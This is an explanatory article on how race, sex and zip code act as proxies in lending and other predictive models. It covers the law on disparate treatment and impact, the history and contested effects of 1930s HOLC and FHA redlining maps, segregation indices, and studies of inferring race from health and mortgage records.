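# How race, sex and zip code in training data carry past discrimination into models

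## What is a demographic proxy?

Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers and courts use statistical models to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan, a patient will fall ill, a defendant will be arrested again or a new employee will do well. These models find patterns in the records of earlier borrowers, patients, defendants and employees. In the United States, many of those people lived under laws and customs that treated them differently by race and sex. Their records often include their race or sex, or information correlated with one of them.

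A proxy is a variable that stands in for another that is missing, unmeasured or forbidden. A demographic proxy either stands in for race, ethnicity, sex or a similar trait, or uses such a trait to stand in for something else. The standard American example is zip code, because many cities are segregated enough that an address gives a fair guess at a resident's race. A lender can therefore delete race from its files and still end up with a model that treats applicants much as a model with race would. This is usually called proxy discrimination. Almost everyone condemns it, but Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that those who condemn it disagree about what it is.

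### How a model learns from past borrowers

A hypothetical applicant for a $10,000 loan has an income of $48,000, four years in her present job, a credit card balance at 70% of its limit, and a zip code. Each of these is a feature, a piece of information that the lender has before it decides and that the model takes as input. To build the model, the lender gathers the same features for thousands of past borrowers, along with a label recording whether each borrower later defaulted. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible. The lender applies this rule to the new applicant, whose label isn't known yet, and the output is a prediction of whether she will default.

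*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, writes the features as $X$, the label as $Y$ and the prediction as $\hat{Y} = f(X)$. Behind the prediction there is usually a score:

$$r(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$$

If $Y = 1$ means default, this is the share of people with features $x$ who default. A cutoff turns the score into a yes or no. If turning away someone who would have repaid costs the lender as much as accepting someone who will default, the best cutoff is one half. If defaults cost more, the lender should refuse people at a lower predicted risk.

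The chapter compares the ideal score to a lookup table. A score of 0.12 for our applicant describes the group of people who share her features, about 12 in 100 of whom default. In practice hardly anyone shares her exact features, because thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion combinations. The algorithm therefore has to pool her with people who resemble her only in some respects. One familiar method, least squares, picks the scoring rule that minimizes the sum of squared gaps between score and label, $\sum_i (r(x_i) - y_i)^2$, over all the past borrowers. This sum doesn't distinguish a feature that causes default from one that merely accompanies it. If past borrowers from her zip code defaulted more often than people elsewhere with similar incomes and balances, her zip code will tend to raise her score.

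### The two directions

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that discrimination law restricts as a basis for decisions. The list depends on the field. For credit, it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, gives the list in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026): race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, plus income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer rights. The Fair Housing Act's list includes disability and familial status but not age or marital status, according to the federal housing department (HUD, 2026). A credit-scoring system may use age, as long as it does not count against elderly applicants. It may not use anything else on the credit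 list, so our applicant's lender cannot put her race or sex into the model.

Demographic data can act as a proxy in two directions, and discussions often run them together.

A protected attribute can stand in for something about a person that nobody recorded. Tschantz credits the legal scholar Deborah Hellman with approaching the subject from this side, which he found rare. Suppose a loan form asks about income but not about family property. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center press release (Rouzer, 2026), puts the gap between Black and white homeownership in 2022 at 30 percentage points, so a race column would give a model some information about property. The model would be using race to estimate wealth, and its estimates would be poor for every Black applicant whose parents own a house. Race or sex can also carry information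 about a person's health, or about how employers and lenders have treated that person before.

A proxy can also be a neutral-looking variable that stands in for a protected attribute. Zip code can stand in for race, partly because of the federal mortgage maps of the 1930s, though their role is much debated. A first name or a college can stand in for race or sex. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives two less familiar examples: a lending algorithm that rejects applicants for having attended a particular high school, and a promotion algorithm that marks employees down for taking more paternity leave.

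People also use this second direction for quite different purposes. Fagan describes an admissions committee that ignores race and instead looks at zip code, high school and parents' income to reach a university's diversity goals. When auditors check a lender for discrimination and have no record of anyone's race, they similarly infer it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes this practice as most prominent in fair lending, and it can distort the audit's results.

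A feature can also be a proxy for a protected trait that is itself a proxy for something else. In the journal version of *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan imagines a bank whose model predicts more defaults among divorced people. The bank is not allowed to refuse loans based on marital status, but it can see whether customers have changed their last names and how many joint accounts they hold. These facts predict default only because they indicate marital status. Marital status is presumably a proxy too, for whether a household has lost its second income or split its savings. If so, better data on household finances would make both the name change and the divorce less useful to the model. Similarly, a zip code may predict default because it indicates race, and race may predict default because it indicates wealth.

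### Capacity and use

The word "proxy" has another ambiguity, which Tschantz illustrates with two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association in the world, which Tschantz calls capacity. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what one model does, which Tschantz calls proxy use.

Proxy capacity is how well a variable reveals a protected attribute. It is a matter of degree and depends on the place where it is measured. Tschantz imagines a hiring model that a vendor sells worldwide and that employers use mostly in Atlanta. One of the model's variables is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. Proxy capacity also depends on the other variables in the dataset. For example, the language a family speaks at home is a weak sign of immigration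 by itself, but a stronger one when combined with the country they live in.

Proxy use occurs when a model relies on a demographic proxy. The simplest test is to change that variable, hold every other feature fixed, and see whether the output changes. If an applicant's score changes when only her zip code is changed, the model relies on zip code.

Capacity and use can occur separately. A lender may collect zip codes, which can indicate race, but train a model that gives them no weight. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of use without capacity, in which a bank records how interested each customer seems in getting a loan, and that interest is independent of race. A model that relies heavily on interest still learns nothing about race from it, and Tschantz would not call interest a proxy.

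Datta and colleagues also describe a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. One of each pair is suburban, and the bank approves applicants from those two and rejects the rest. Zip code determines every decision and also predicts race, so the simple test flags it. But the bank's rule uses zip code only to tell whether an applicant lives in a suburb, which in this example is unrelated to race. Datta and colleagues look inside the model for an intermediate quantity that both predicts race and affects the output. There is none here, so they don't count this as proxy use. That seems the better reading of what it means to rely on zip code as a proxy.

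In their last example, a bank approves keen applicants from mostly white zip codes and lukewarm applicants from mostly Black zip codes, and refuses everyone else. If half the applicants in every zip code are keen, every zip code has a 50% approval rate, and comparing approval rates by race shows no difference. Yet the bank refuses every keen applicant from a mostly Black zip code. Its model uses zip code as a proxy for race, and approving people who were unlikely to take the loan hides the discrimination.

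Neither a correlation nor a table of outcomes is enough to establish proxy use. An auditor who shows that a company's variables predict race accurately has shown only that they have the capacity to serve as proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) makes the same point about insurance prices, where such a test establishes the potential for proxy discrimination but not its extent in any particular pricing model. Capacity is also easy to find. Nearly every interesting variable correlates a little with race, and Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature. There are rival theories about what is required, beyond capacity and use, for something to count as discrimination.

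### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law sorts discrimination claims under two headings.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A lender commits it by marking applicants down for being women, or by choosing a zip code rule to keep Black applicants out.

Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intends that result. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established the doctrine, the employer required a high school diploma that had little to do with competence in the jobs it was required for.

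If any discrimination law covers a trained model's use of proxies, most of that use would fall under disparate impact, because the algorithm picks up zip code when it reduces error, and no one at the bank needs to know why it does. The Supreme Court has recognized disparate-impact claims in employment (*Griggs*) and in housing (a 2015 case), but has never ruled on them under the credit statute. For decades, federal credit regulations cited legislative history to support such claims. The CFPB reversed that position in April 2026. Under its new rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only when it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. The change took effect on July 21, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

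On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop the rule, according to Rouzer, who reports for one of the organizations representing them. Some states are moving in the opposite direction, and the industry is suing there. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes lenders' complaint that New Jersey's rule pushes them toward race-conscious choices.

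### The argument in four steps

The charge that models carry past discrimination forward depends on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, proof that zip codes predict race does not show that any lender's model relies on them.

1. The data record unequal treatment. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, describe data that pass on the prejudices of earlier decision makers and data that reflect biases across society at large. A particular dataset may do neither for the outcome in question. Groups can differ for other reasons, and some labels leave less room for prejudice than others: a missed payment depends less on an official's discretion than an arrest does.

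2. The variable tracks the group. This fails wherever the correlation is missing among the people the model actually scores. In an evenly mixed town, zip code says almost nothing about race, whatever the national figures are.

3. The model applies the group's pattern to individuals. It may not, if it gives the variable no weight, or if it has enough detail on each applicant's own finances that the neighborhood average adds nothing. It may also use the variable for a reason that has little to do with the group. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, Tschantz notes, but a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia from the test is relying on the gene.

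4. The decision repeats the disadvantage. A high risk score hurts an applicant when the lender responds with a refusal or a higher price. Other institutions respond differently. The textbook's example is a school that predicts which students are likely to drop out and then gives them extra support, in which case a score that ran high for a disadvantaged group would send help its way.

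## How did US neighborhoods come to carry information about race?

Between 1900 and 1960, American cities became so segregated that an address could hint at a resident's race. City councils, developers, real estate agents, neighbors who made threats, and federal officials all contributed. The best-known evidence is a set of color-coded maps that a federal agency drew in the late 1930s. Economists disagree about how much of the segregation these maps caused, though many accounts treat them as its origin.

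### Zoning, deeds and the realtors' code

In the 1910s, Atlanta, Baltimore, Louisville, St. Louis and at least five other cities passed zoning laws that assigned blocks or districts by race. State courts threw out several, and in 1917 the Supreme Court ruled against Louisville's. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) reports that some cities kept trying to zone by race after that ruling.

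Private contracts also kept neighborhoods segregated. A racially restrictive covenant is a clause in a deed that bars people of a given race from buying, leasing or occupying the property. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) explains that such a clause generally "runs with the land", so it binds every later owner. A developer who put covenants into the first deeds of a subdivision could keep it white long after selling the last lot. Covenants survived court challenges until 1948, when the Supreme Court made them unenforceable in *Shelley v. Kraemer*. Many deeds still contain the wording. Brooks estimates that covenants in Chicago continued to affect neighborhoods after the ruling, perhaps because they signaled to buyers what sort of neighbors to expect.

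The 1924 code of ethics of the National Association of Real Estate Boards barred agents from helping to introduce into a neighborhood "members of any race or nationality" whose presence would lower property values. Agents who broke the code risked expulsion. A 1923 book, which the association's executive secretary endorsed, taught that one Black family could depress prices on a white street and recommended segregation as the solution. Several of the academics and appraisers who stressed the racial mix of neighborhoods later helped run research at the two federal housing agencies of the 1930s.

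Segregation was well under way before the federal government had much of a housing policy. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues cite preliminary calculations for 134 cities in which segregation rose in every decade from 1900 to 1940, in both the North and the South, whether measured by street, census district or ward.

### The HOLC grades

During the Depression, about 40% of home borrowers fell behind on their payments. In June 1933 the federal government set up the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which bought troubled mortgages from lenders and refinanced them over fifteen years at 4.5%. It took on more than a million loans in three years. It lent to Black borrowers and charged them the same rate as everyone else. In 1940 Black households accounted for 4.5% of the mortgages HOLC held, which matched their share of nonfarm homeowners, and 2.6% of the mortgages held by all other lenders.

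In 1935, with roughly 90% of this lending finished, the agency began to survey local mortgage markets. By 1940 it had drawn "residential security maps" of 239 cities, by the count of Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*. Local professionals supplied most of the judgments. In Cleveland, for example, 19 realtors helped to inspect and describe 189 areas. Each area received one of four grades:

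| Grade | Color | Typical description | What lenders did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | New, well planned, not yet fully built up | Lent up to 75–80% of the appraised value |
| B | Blue | Fully built, still good but no longer the newest | Stayed 10–15% under their limit |
| C | Yellow | Aging, with "infiltration of a lower grade population" | Lent more cautiously |
| D | Red | The changes under way in C areas had already happened | Lent on the hardest terms or refused |

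Race was one of several criteria, along with the age and condition of the housing, transport, parks and the residents' economic status. Appraisers had to consider the "infiltration" of Black or foreign families, and their forms described the presence of minorities as "detrimental", according to *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination* (2024). The description of a C area also mentioned "expiring restrictions or lack of them", presumably deed restrictions, including racial covenants. Sometimes race decided the grade. In Tacoma, Washington, an appraiser wrote that one red area might have counted as a "low yellow" without its Black and "low class Foreign" residents. Aaronson and colleagues found many other descriptions in which race seems to have been the deciding factor.

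Redlining, which means refusing or restricting credit or insurance because of a neighborhood's racial or ethnic makeup, probably gets its name from the red shading on these maps.

The red grade was an uneven proxy for race. In the ten large northern cities and boroughs that Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues studied, over 97% of Black residents in 1930 lived in areas that the HOLC would later color red. Yet 82% of all residents in those areas were white, as were 92% of the homeowners. A yellow, blue or green grade therefore nearly ruled out Black residents, but someone living in a red area was still over four times as likely to be white as not. Another federal agency already had a more precise way to find Black households.

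### What the FHA would insure

Congress created the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) in 1934. The FHA insured mortgages from private lenders, who in return had to offer buyers lower rates, longer terms and smaller down payments. By 1949 the agency was insuring the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

The law required insured loans to be "economically sound". FHA officials took this to mean they should consider the risk that a neighborhood would change during the life of the loan, and they believed that prices fell when Black families moved into white areas. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, accept that this belief was correct, given how white buyers behaved at the time, but add that the FHA's response probably made the effect worse. The agency's 1934 manual listed "undesirable racial or nationality groups"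 among the adverse influences on a neighborhood and rated mortgages higher in places protected against them. This wording makes protection an advantage rather than a requirement, although *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* describes racial covenants as a condition of FHA insurance. The difference may have been small for a developer who wanted buyers with insured loans.

The FHA worked from data on individual city blocks. Under July 1935 instructions, which its economists wrote with other agencies, mapmakers were to mark every block where at least 10% of households were not white. Four or more such blocks in a row formed a "non-white economic area". The mapmakers then grouped the remaining blocks by average rent. This was in effect a small risk model with two features, race and average rent. Homer Hoyt, the FHA's principal housing economist, wrote in 1939 that "even one nonwhite person" on a white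 block might start a transition.

Researchers long had trouble measuring the results because the FHA destroyed its records of where the insured homes were. Fishback, Rose and colleagues instead used county mortgage records to collect more than 16,000 loans, covering every loan that the HOLC refinanced or the FHA insured during the 1930s in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, North Carolina. The HOLC had refinanced homes all over each city, while the FHA had largely avoided the poorer central neighborhoods where most Black borrowers lived. In Baltimore, only 25 Black households received FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, according to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022). Many of the 25 lived in Morgan Park, a new, well-built Black suburb whose covenants barred white occupants.

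Lenders could make sound loans without following the FHA's rule. Savings and loan associations, whose leaders held much the same prejudices, kept lending in neighborhoods the FHA rejected. They adjusted the down payment and the length of the loan to the risk they saw.

Congress outlawed racial discrimination in housing with the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 had regulators examine whether banks were lending enough to people with low and moderate incomes in the areas they served. By then, many families whom the Federal Housing Administration had turned away had missed a generation of rising house prices, and large numbers of white families had moved to suburbs where the agency readily insured mortgages.

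### How much did the maps do?

Aaronson and colleagues tried to measure what happened to neighborhoods after the HOLC graded them. Comparing homes a few blocks apart, on either side of a line between a C area and a D area, can't by itself isolate the effect of the grades, because the two sides already differed. Within a quarter mile of such lines, the D side was 8.6% Black in 1930, compared with 2.4% on the C side, and the gap had more than doubled since 1910. It might have kept growing even without the maps.

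They therefore looked for imaginary boundaries with the same history. They laid a half-mile grid over each city and kept the grid lines that didn't coincide with a real HOLC boundary. A statistical model then used the gaps across each line from 1910 to 1930, in race, homeownership, house values and so on, to estimate the probability $p$ that the line was a real boundary. Each imaginary line received the weight

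$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the ones that most resembled real boundaries counted most. Before the maps, the weighted imaginary lines and the real ones behaved almost identically. Afterwards they parted. Across the imaginary lines, the gap in Black share had vanished by 1960. Across the real ones it reached about 11 percentage points in 1970, then shrank to about 3 by 2010.

A variant of the test uses only real boundaries to which the model gave a low probability because the areas on either side were so alike. The mapmakers may have drawn them simply to close off a shape. The gap in Black share across these boundaries was below one percentage point through 1930 and was 9 points by 1970.

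Aaronson and colleagues also compared whole cities. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so they compared 27 mapped cities of 40,000 to 50,000 people with 26 unmapped cities of 30,000 to 40,000. In 1930 the homeownership rate was 48% in the mapped cities and 46% in the unmapped ones. By 1980 it was 55% in the mapped cities and 58% in the unmapped ones. House values and rents also grew more slowly in the mapped cities, and the Black share of the population rose faster. When they repeated the comparison with a cutoff of 25,000 people, where no mapping rule applied, most of these differences disappeared.

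They used the unlikely boundaries to estimate how much of the difference between entire D and C neighborhoods the maps could explain. Averaged over 1950 to 1980, the gap in Black share had grown by roughly 5 percentage points at those boundaries and was about 22 points between whole neighborhoods, so the maps could explain around a quarter of the gap between whole neighborhoods. Their published estimates are 15 to 30% for Black share and homeownership, and 40% for house values. After 1980, the estimates fall to between zero and 20%. All of these estimates assume that the maps had as much effect in the middle of a neighborhood as within a quarter mile of its edge, which a comparison of edges can't establish.

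Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues asked why nearly all Black families ended up in the red areas. They built an index of economic distress for each small census district from rents, house prices, occupations and other measures that left out race. If assessors had marked districts down for being Black, the Black districts graded D should have looked better off than the white districts graded D, because some of the Black districts would have earned a C on the other measures. Instead they looked worse off, which makes widespread marking down unlikely, though an average can easily hide cases like Tacoma. The index still reflects race indirectly, because discrimination had already shaped what Black residents earned and what their homes were worth.

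They then tested whether mapmakers had shifted the boundaries slightly to include Black households, and found a small cluster of these households just inside the D zones. Moving every C–D boundary 100 meters inward would have taken 20% of Black households out of the D zones, while excluding only the unexplained cluster would have taken out about 3%. They conclude that racial bias in drawing the maps explains 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black residents in D zones. Most of these residents lived so deep inside poor neighborhoods that no plausible redrawing would have changed their grade.

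These percentages are compatible with those of Aaronson and colleagues, because they concern how the maps were made, while Aaronson and colleagues measured the maps' effects. Even fairly accurate maps could have done harm if lenders treated a neighborhood's low grade as a reason not to lend there.

Researchers mainly disagree over whether anyone used the maps enough to produce such effects. The HOLC made few copies, kept them confidential, and had nearly finished its own lending before it drew the maps. It gave the FHA three or four copies between 1937 and 1940, but Fishback, Rose and colleagues found that the FHA had avoided the same neighborhoods from the start and barely changed its pattern afterwards. If the maps didn't guide lending, the D side of a boundary may have declined for reasons that local realtors could already see when they drew the line. The realtors' forecasts were fairly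 accurate, as areas they marked as improving did much better over the 1930s than areas they marked as declining.

Aaronson and colleagues reply that the HOLC's parent agency spread its appraisal methods widely, even where the maps didn't circulate. They also point to Chicago, where the FHA's own map survives and agrees with the HOLC grade for about 82% of the population. They accept that where the two maps agree, their estimates capture the combined effects of both agencies. Some of what they call the effect of the HOLC maps may therefore be the effect of FHA insurance. The maps may also have influenced other urban policies, according to a Chicago Fed summary of their side's research, which describes this possibility as unstudied.

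The comparison of cities is the best evidence that the maps themselves mattered, since realtors' skill at forecasting shouldn't jump when a city passes 40,000 people. But it rests on 53 small cities, and the dispute is mostly about large ones. A more recent paper, *Sorting or Siting?*, uses machine learning to predict the grades that unmapped cities would have received, and also concludes that the maps increased segregation, especially in low-income neighborhoods. This makes it harder to believe that the maps had no effect, but it doesn't explain how confidential maps could have had one.

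Some current research leaves out these difficulties. The HOLC stopped lending in 1936 and closed in 1951, but *Estimating the Causal Effect of Redlining on Present-day Air Pollution* (2025) describes the grading system as operating until 1974 and directly influencing lending decisions.

### Why "the maps caused it" is too simple

Even by Aaronson and colleagues' estimates, the maps caused at most 30% of the difference in Black population share between D and C neighborhoods in the decades after the war. Covenants, racial zoning, the realtors' code and low Black incomes all predated the maps. The FHA had its own data and method. Highways, public housing and urban renewal came later, and their planners often chose neighborhoods that were already poor and Black. The grades have also lost much of their connection to race. In 1980, D areas were 46% Black and C areas were 31% Black. By 2010, the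 figures were 36% and 29%.

The dispute has limited importance for someone building a model today, because both explanations give the link between address and race a structural cause. A structural cause is a law, institution or lasting condition that produces a difference between groups, as opposed to a trait of their members. If Aaronson and colleagues are right, federal maps pushed Black families and falling house values into the same places. If Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues are right, the maps recorded the effects of existing discrimination in jobs, schools and housing, which would have continued without the maps. A model that finds more defaults in a formerly redlined zip code may therefore be picking up missing family wealth, old housing or a shortage of banks, rather than the character of the residents.

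Features other than the address also carry these traces. In *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps on Place-Based Measures*, Aaronson, Faber and colleagues (2020) applied the same boundary methods to credit records from 1999 to 2016. Credit scores averaged 8 to 9 points lower on the lower-graded side of a boundary, on a scale from 280 to 850, and the share of borrowers with subprime scores was about 3 percentage points higher. The sample covers only 30 cities, and the objection about realtors who could forecast applies here too. The laws of 1968 to 1977 are an obvious possible explanation for why the gaps in race and housing narrowed after 1970. Aaronson and colleagues think these laws may have helped but can't show it, because federal laws took effect everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected cities for comparison.

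### What an address reveals today

Segregation between Black and white Americans has fallen a long way. Carlson, Logan and Won, in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, followed 219 metropolitan areas and found that it peaked around 1960 and is now below its 1930 level. The usual measure is the index of dissimilarity. If census tract $i$ holds $b_i$ of a metropolitan area's $B$ Black residents and $w_i$ of its $W$ white residents, the index is

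$$D = 100 \times \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\frac{b_i}{B} - \frac{w_i}{W}\right|$$

The Black-white dissimilarity index runs from 0, when every census tract has the same mix of Black and white residents, to 100, when no tract has both groups. It equals the percentage of Black residents who would have to move to a different tract to even out the distribution. *Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) puts the national average at 77 in 1980 and 55 in 2020. In 2020, the index was about 46 for Hispanic and white residents and about 40 for Asian and white residents.

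Individual places differ widely from the averages. In 2020 the Black–white index was 77 in Newark, 75 in Milwaukee and Detroit, and 74 in New York and Chicago. In metropolitan areas where fewer than 5% of residents are Black, it averaged 34.

Dissimilarity doesn't directly show how well an address identifies one person's race. For that it helps to know who lives in the neighborhood of a typical member of each group. Logan and Stults give these averages for metropolitan areas in 2020:

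| Typical neighborhood of a resident who is | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| Black | 34% | 41% | 17% | 6% |
| Hispanic | 34% | 12% | 45% | 8% |
| Asian | 44% | 10% | 19% | 25% |

Suppose an analyst knows only which tract each person lives in, and uses the tract's Black share as the probability that the person is Black. That estimate would average 41% for Black residents and 9% for white residents. Across thousands of loan applicants, it would separate the two groups clearly, but it would often be wrong about an individual. The estimate is much better in metropolitan Detroit, where the average Black resident lives in a tract that is three-quarters Black.

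A zip code is usually less precise than a census tract. Tracts average about 4,000 people, and most zip codes in cities hold more than that and so mix more kinds of neighborhood. But even a lender that replaced the zip code with the name of the town would still collect a good deal of information about race. Carlson and colleagues found that nearly half of all Black–white segregation in metropolitan areas now lies between cities and their suburbs, or between one suburb and another. Those divisions became substantial only after 1950, long after the HOLC finished its maps.

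## How can a model recover race or sex after the column is deleted?

A lender that deletes race from its files still has to predict repayment from whatever is left, and that usually includes an address.

### Two zip codes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. If every applicant got a loan, 90% of group A and 80% of group B would repay. The applicants come from two zip codes, and each group's repayment rate is the same in both.

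| | Group A | Group B | Would repay | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip 1 | 400 | 100 | 360 + 80 = 440 | 88% |
| Zip 2 | 100 | 400 | 90 + 320 = 410 | 82% |

The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on zip code alone. The model's best prediction for each person is the average repayment rate in their zip code, 88% in zip 1 and 82% in zip 2. If the lender approves anyone with a predicted rate of at least 85%, it approves everyone in zip 1 and no one in zip 2, which amounts to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. It rejects 410 people who would have repaid, 320 of them from group B.

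A 10-point gap in repayment has become a 60-point gap in approvals. Yet living in one zip code rather than the other has no effect on whether anyone repays. Zip code predicts repayment only because it predicts group, as the formula for the score makes plain:

$$r(\text{zip}) = 0.90 \cdot P(A \mid \text{zip}) + 0.80 \cdot P(B \mid \text{zip}) = 0.80 + 0.10 \cdot P(A \mid \text{zip})$$

The score is above 85% exactly when $P(A \mid \text{zip})$ is above one half. So the lender approves the applicants who, judging by zip code, are more likely to belong to A than to B.

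With the group column, the model would have approved everyone in group A and no one in group B. Without it, the model approves the 100 members of B who live in zip 1 and rejects the 100 members of A who live in zip 2, although 90 of them would have repaid. These 200 people get the other group's outcome because zip code predicts group membership incorrectly 20% of the time. With more features, a model could predict group membership more accurately.

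### Many weak clues

A model can infer a protected attribute after its column is deleted if other features carry the same information, which is called redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early computer science paper on the problem, gives the example of a gay Facebook user. Deleting the user's sex and the sex they are interested in would almost surely not hide that they are gay, because months of online activity carry the same information. The paper also treats redlining as a form of discrimination based on redundant encoding.

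No single feature has to be very informative. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a store card, so that guessing someone's group from the card alone is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the lender has an odd number $n$ of yes-or-no features, each as weak as this one, and guesses the group that most of them point to. The chance of guessing correctly is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{\,n-k}$$

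This comes to 68% with 5 features, about 85% with 25 and about 98% with 101.

In the example above, where the groups are the same size, this majority vote would also decide the loans, because the score passes 85% when A becomes the more likely group. A lender with 101 of these features and no group column would approve about 98% of group A and 2% of group B, almost exactly as it would have with the column.

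The calculation assumes that the features are independent within each group. Among members of group A, for example, knowing whether someone has a store card must not help to predict whether they rent their home. Real features are rarely independent. Income, rent, savings and the age of a car tend to be correlated, so a fifth feature mostly repeats information from the first four. In the extreme case, 101 copies of one feature still predict the group correctly only 60% of the time.

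Even small correlations do a lot of damage. If every pair of features has a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the share of features that point to a person's true group has the variance

$$\frac{0.24}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

When $\rho$ is zero, this variance shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so the majority of features almost always indicates the right group. If the features are positively correlated, it levels off at $0.24\rho$. With a correlation of just 0.1, 101 features identify the group roughly 73% of the time, compared with 98% if they were uncorrelated, and adding thousands more would barely help. How accurately redundant encoding reveals the group therefore depends on how strongly the features are correlated in the data.

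### A test on 5.2 million patients

Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, found that many people had repeated the theory but few had tested it on large real datasets. They used American family doctors' records on 5,178,620 patients who had reported their race or ethnicity, with 1,232 features per patient. Twenty-one of the features came from name and address, such as the racial makeup of people with the same surname. In the census tables, 93% of people named Lopez are Hispanic, while people named Smith are 71% white and 23% Black. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard method for estimating race from surname and address, uses these name and address features too. The other 1,211 included age, sex, marital status, language, insurance, doctor visits, allergies, blood pressure and 1,000 diagnosis codes.

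Cheng and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. Using only name and address, it correctly classified 88.1% of patients into one of six racial and ethnic groups. With all 1,232 features, it reached 89.2%.

Both figures overstate how well the models perform, because guessing "white" for everyone would have been right 75% of the time. The model correctly identified only 40% of Black patients from name and address, and 44% with everything included. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the share stayed at around 7%. A summary score that counts every group equally, with 1 as perfect, rose from 0.585 to 0.621. When Cheng and colleagues left out name and address, the model improved with each new set of health features but still performed worse than the model that had only name and address.

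Their figures on individual diagnoses suggest why. Sickle cell disorders appear in the records of 67 in 10,000 Black patients and 3 in 10,000 white patients, so the diagnosis is a strong clue to race, but over 99% of Black patients don't have it. Diabetes is common, but it is a weak clue because 19% of Black patients and 13% of white patients have it. Many of the common diagnoses also occur together. Patients with diabetes are more likely to have obesity and kidney disease, so those diagnoses add less information about race once diabetes is known.

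This is good evidence that not every sufficiently large dataset reveals race almost perfectly, but weaker evidence that deleting the race column works. Cheng and colleagues mainly asked what health records add for someone who already has a name and address, and a company that wants to hide race would presumably delete those first. They also reduced more than 68,000 possible diagnosis codes to 1,000, and warn that other kinds of data may behave differently.

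One study that Cheng and colleagues cite came closer to the accuracy of the conventional method, which predicts race from names and addresses. The study trained a neural network on 15,000 demographic and diagnosis features from anonymized records in Chicago and New York, and reached an AUC of 0.83. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen person outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The conventional method scored 0.86 on Cheng and colleagues' own patients, though the two studies' patients and racial categories differed.

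### Mortgage applications in Boston

Financial records may reveal more about race than medical records, because wealth differs so much between Black and white families. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) used a Boston Federal Reserve dataset of mortgage applications to predict whether each applicant was Black, once from zip code areas alone and once from the information in the applications, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Lenders have long relied on most of this information, and it gave more accurate predictions than zip code areas at nearly every cutoff.

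According to the article's text, the application data is a better proxy than zip code, but the article prints an AUC of 0.86 for zip code areas and 0.79 for the application data. The two numbers have probably been swapped, so the size of the advantage is unclear. If the text is right, a lender that deletes zip code and keeps the rest of the application has deleted the weaker proxy.

Gillis also recovered marital status (AUC 0.90) and whether an applicant was older than the local median age (AUC 0.84) from the remaining data. The data came from conventional application forms, and Gillis expects that lenders with data on shopping or phone use could recover more.

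In another experiment, Gillis trained a model to predict default without race, and then again without race or the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risk of white and nonwhite borrowers shrank but didn't disappear. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the model reconstructed race, because any model that uses income will predict different risks for two groups with different incomes. The dataset also had no record of who defaulted, so Gillis simulated defaults from the pattern of past loan denials, and some of the gap may come from how lenders made those decisions. The comparison with zip codes doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't use defaults.

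The Boston result is consistent with that of Cheng and colleagues. They started with a surname, a first name and a census block group, which together predict race far better than a zip code does, so other features could add less.

### X-rays, doctors' notes and police reports

Images and free text contain a great deal that nobody chose to record, unlike a loan application, where someone chose each column. This makes it much harder to know what to delete from them.

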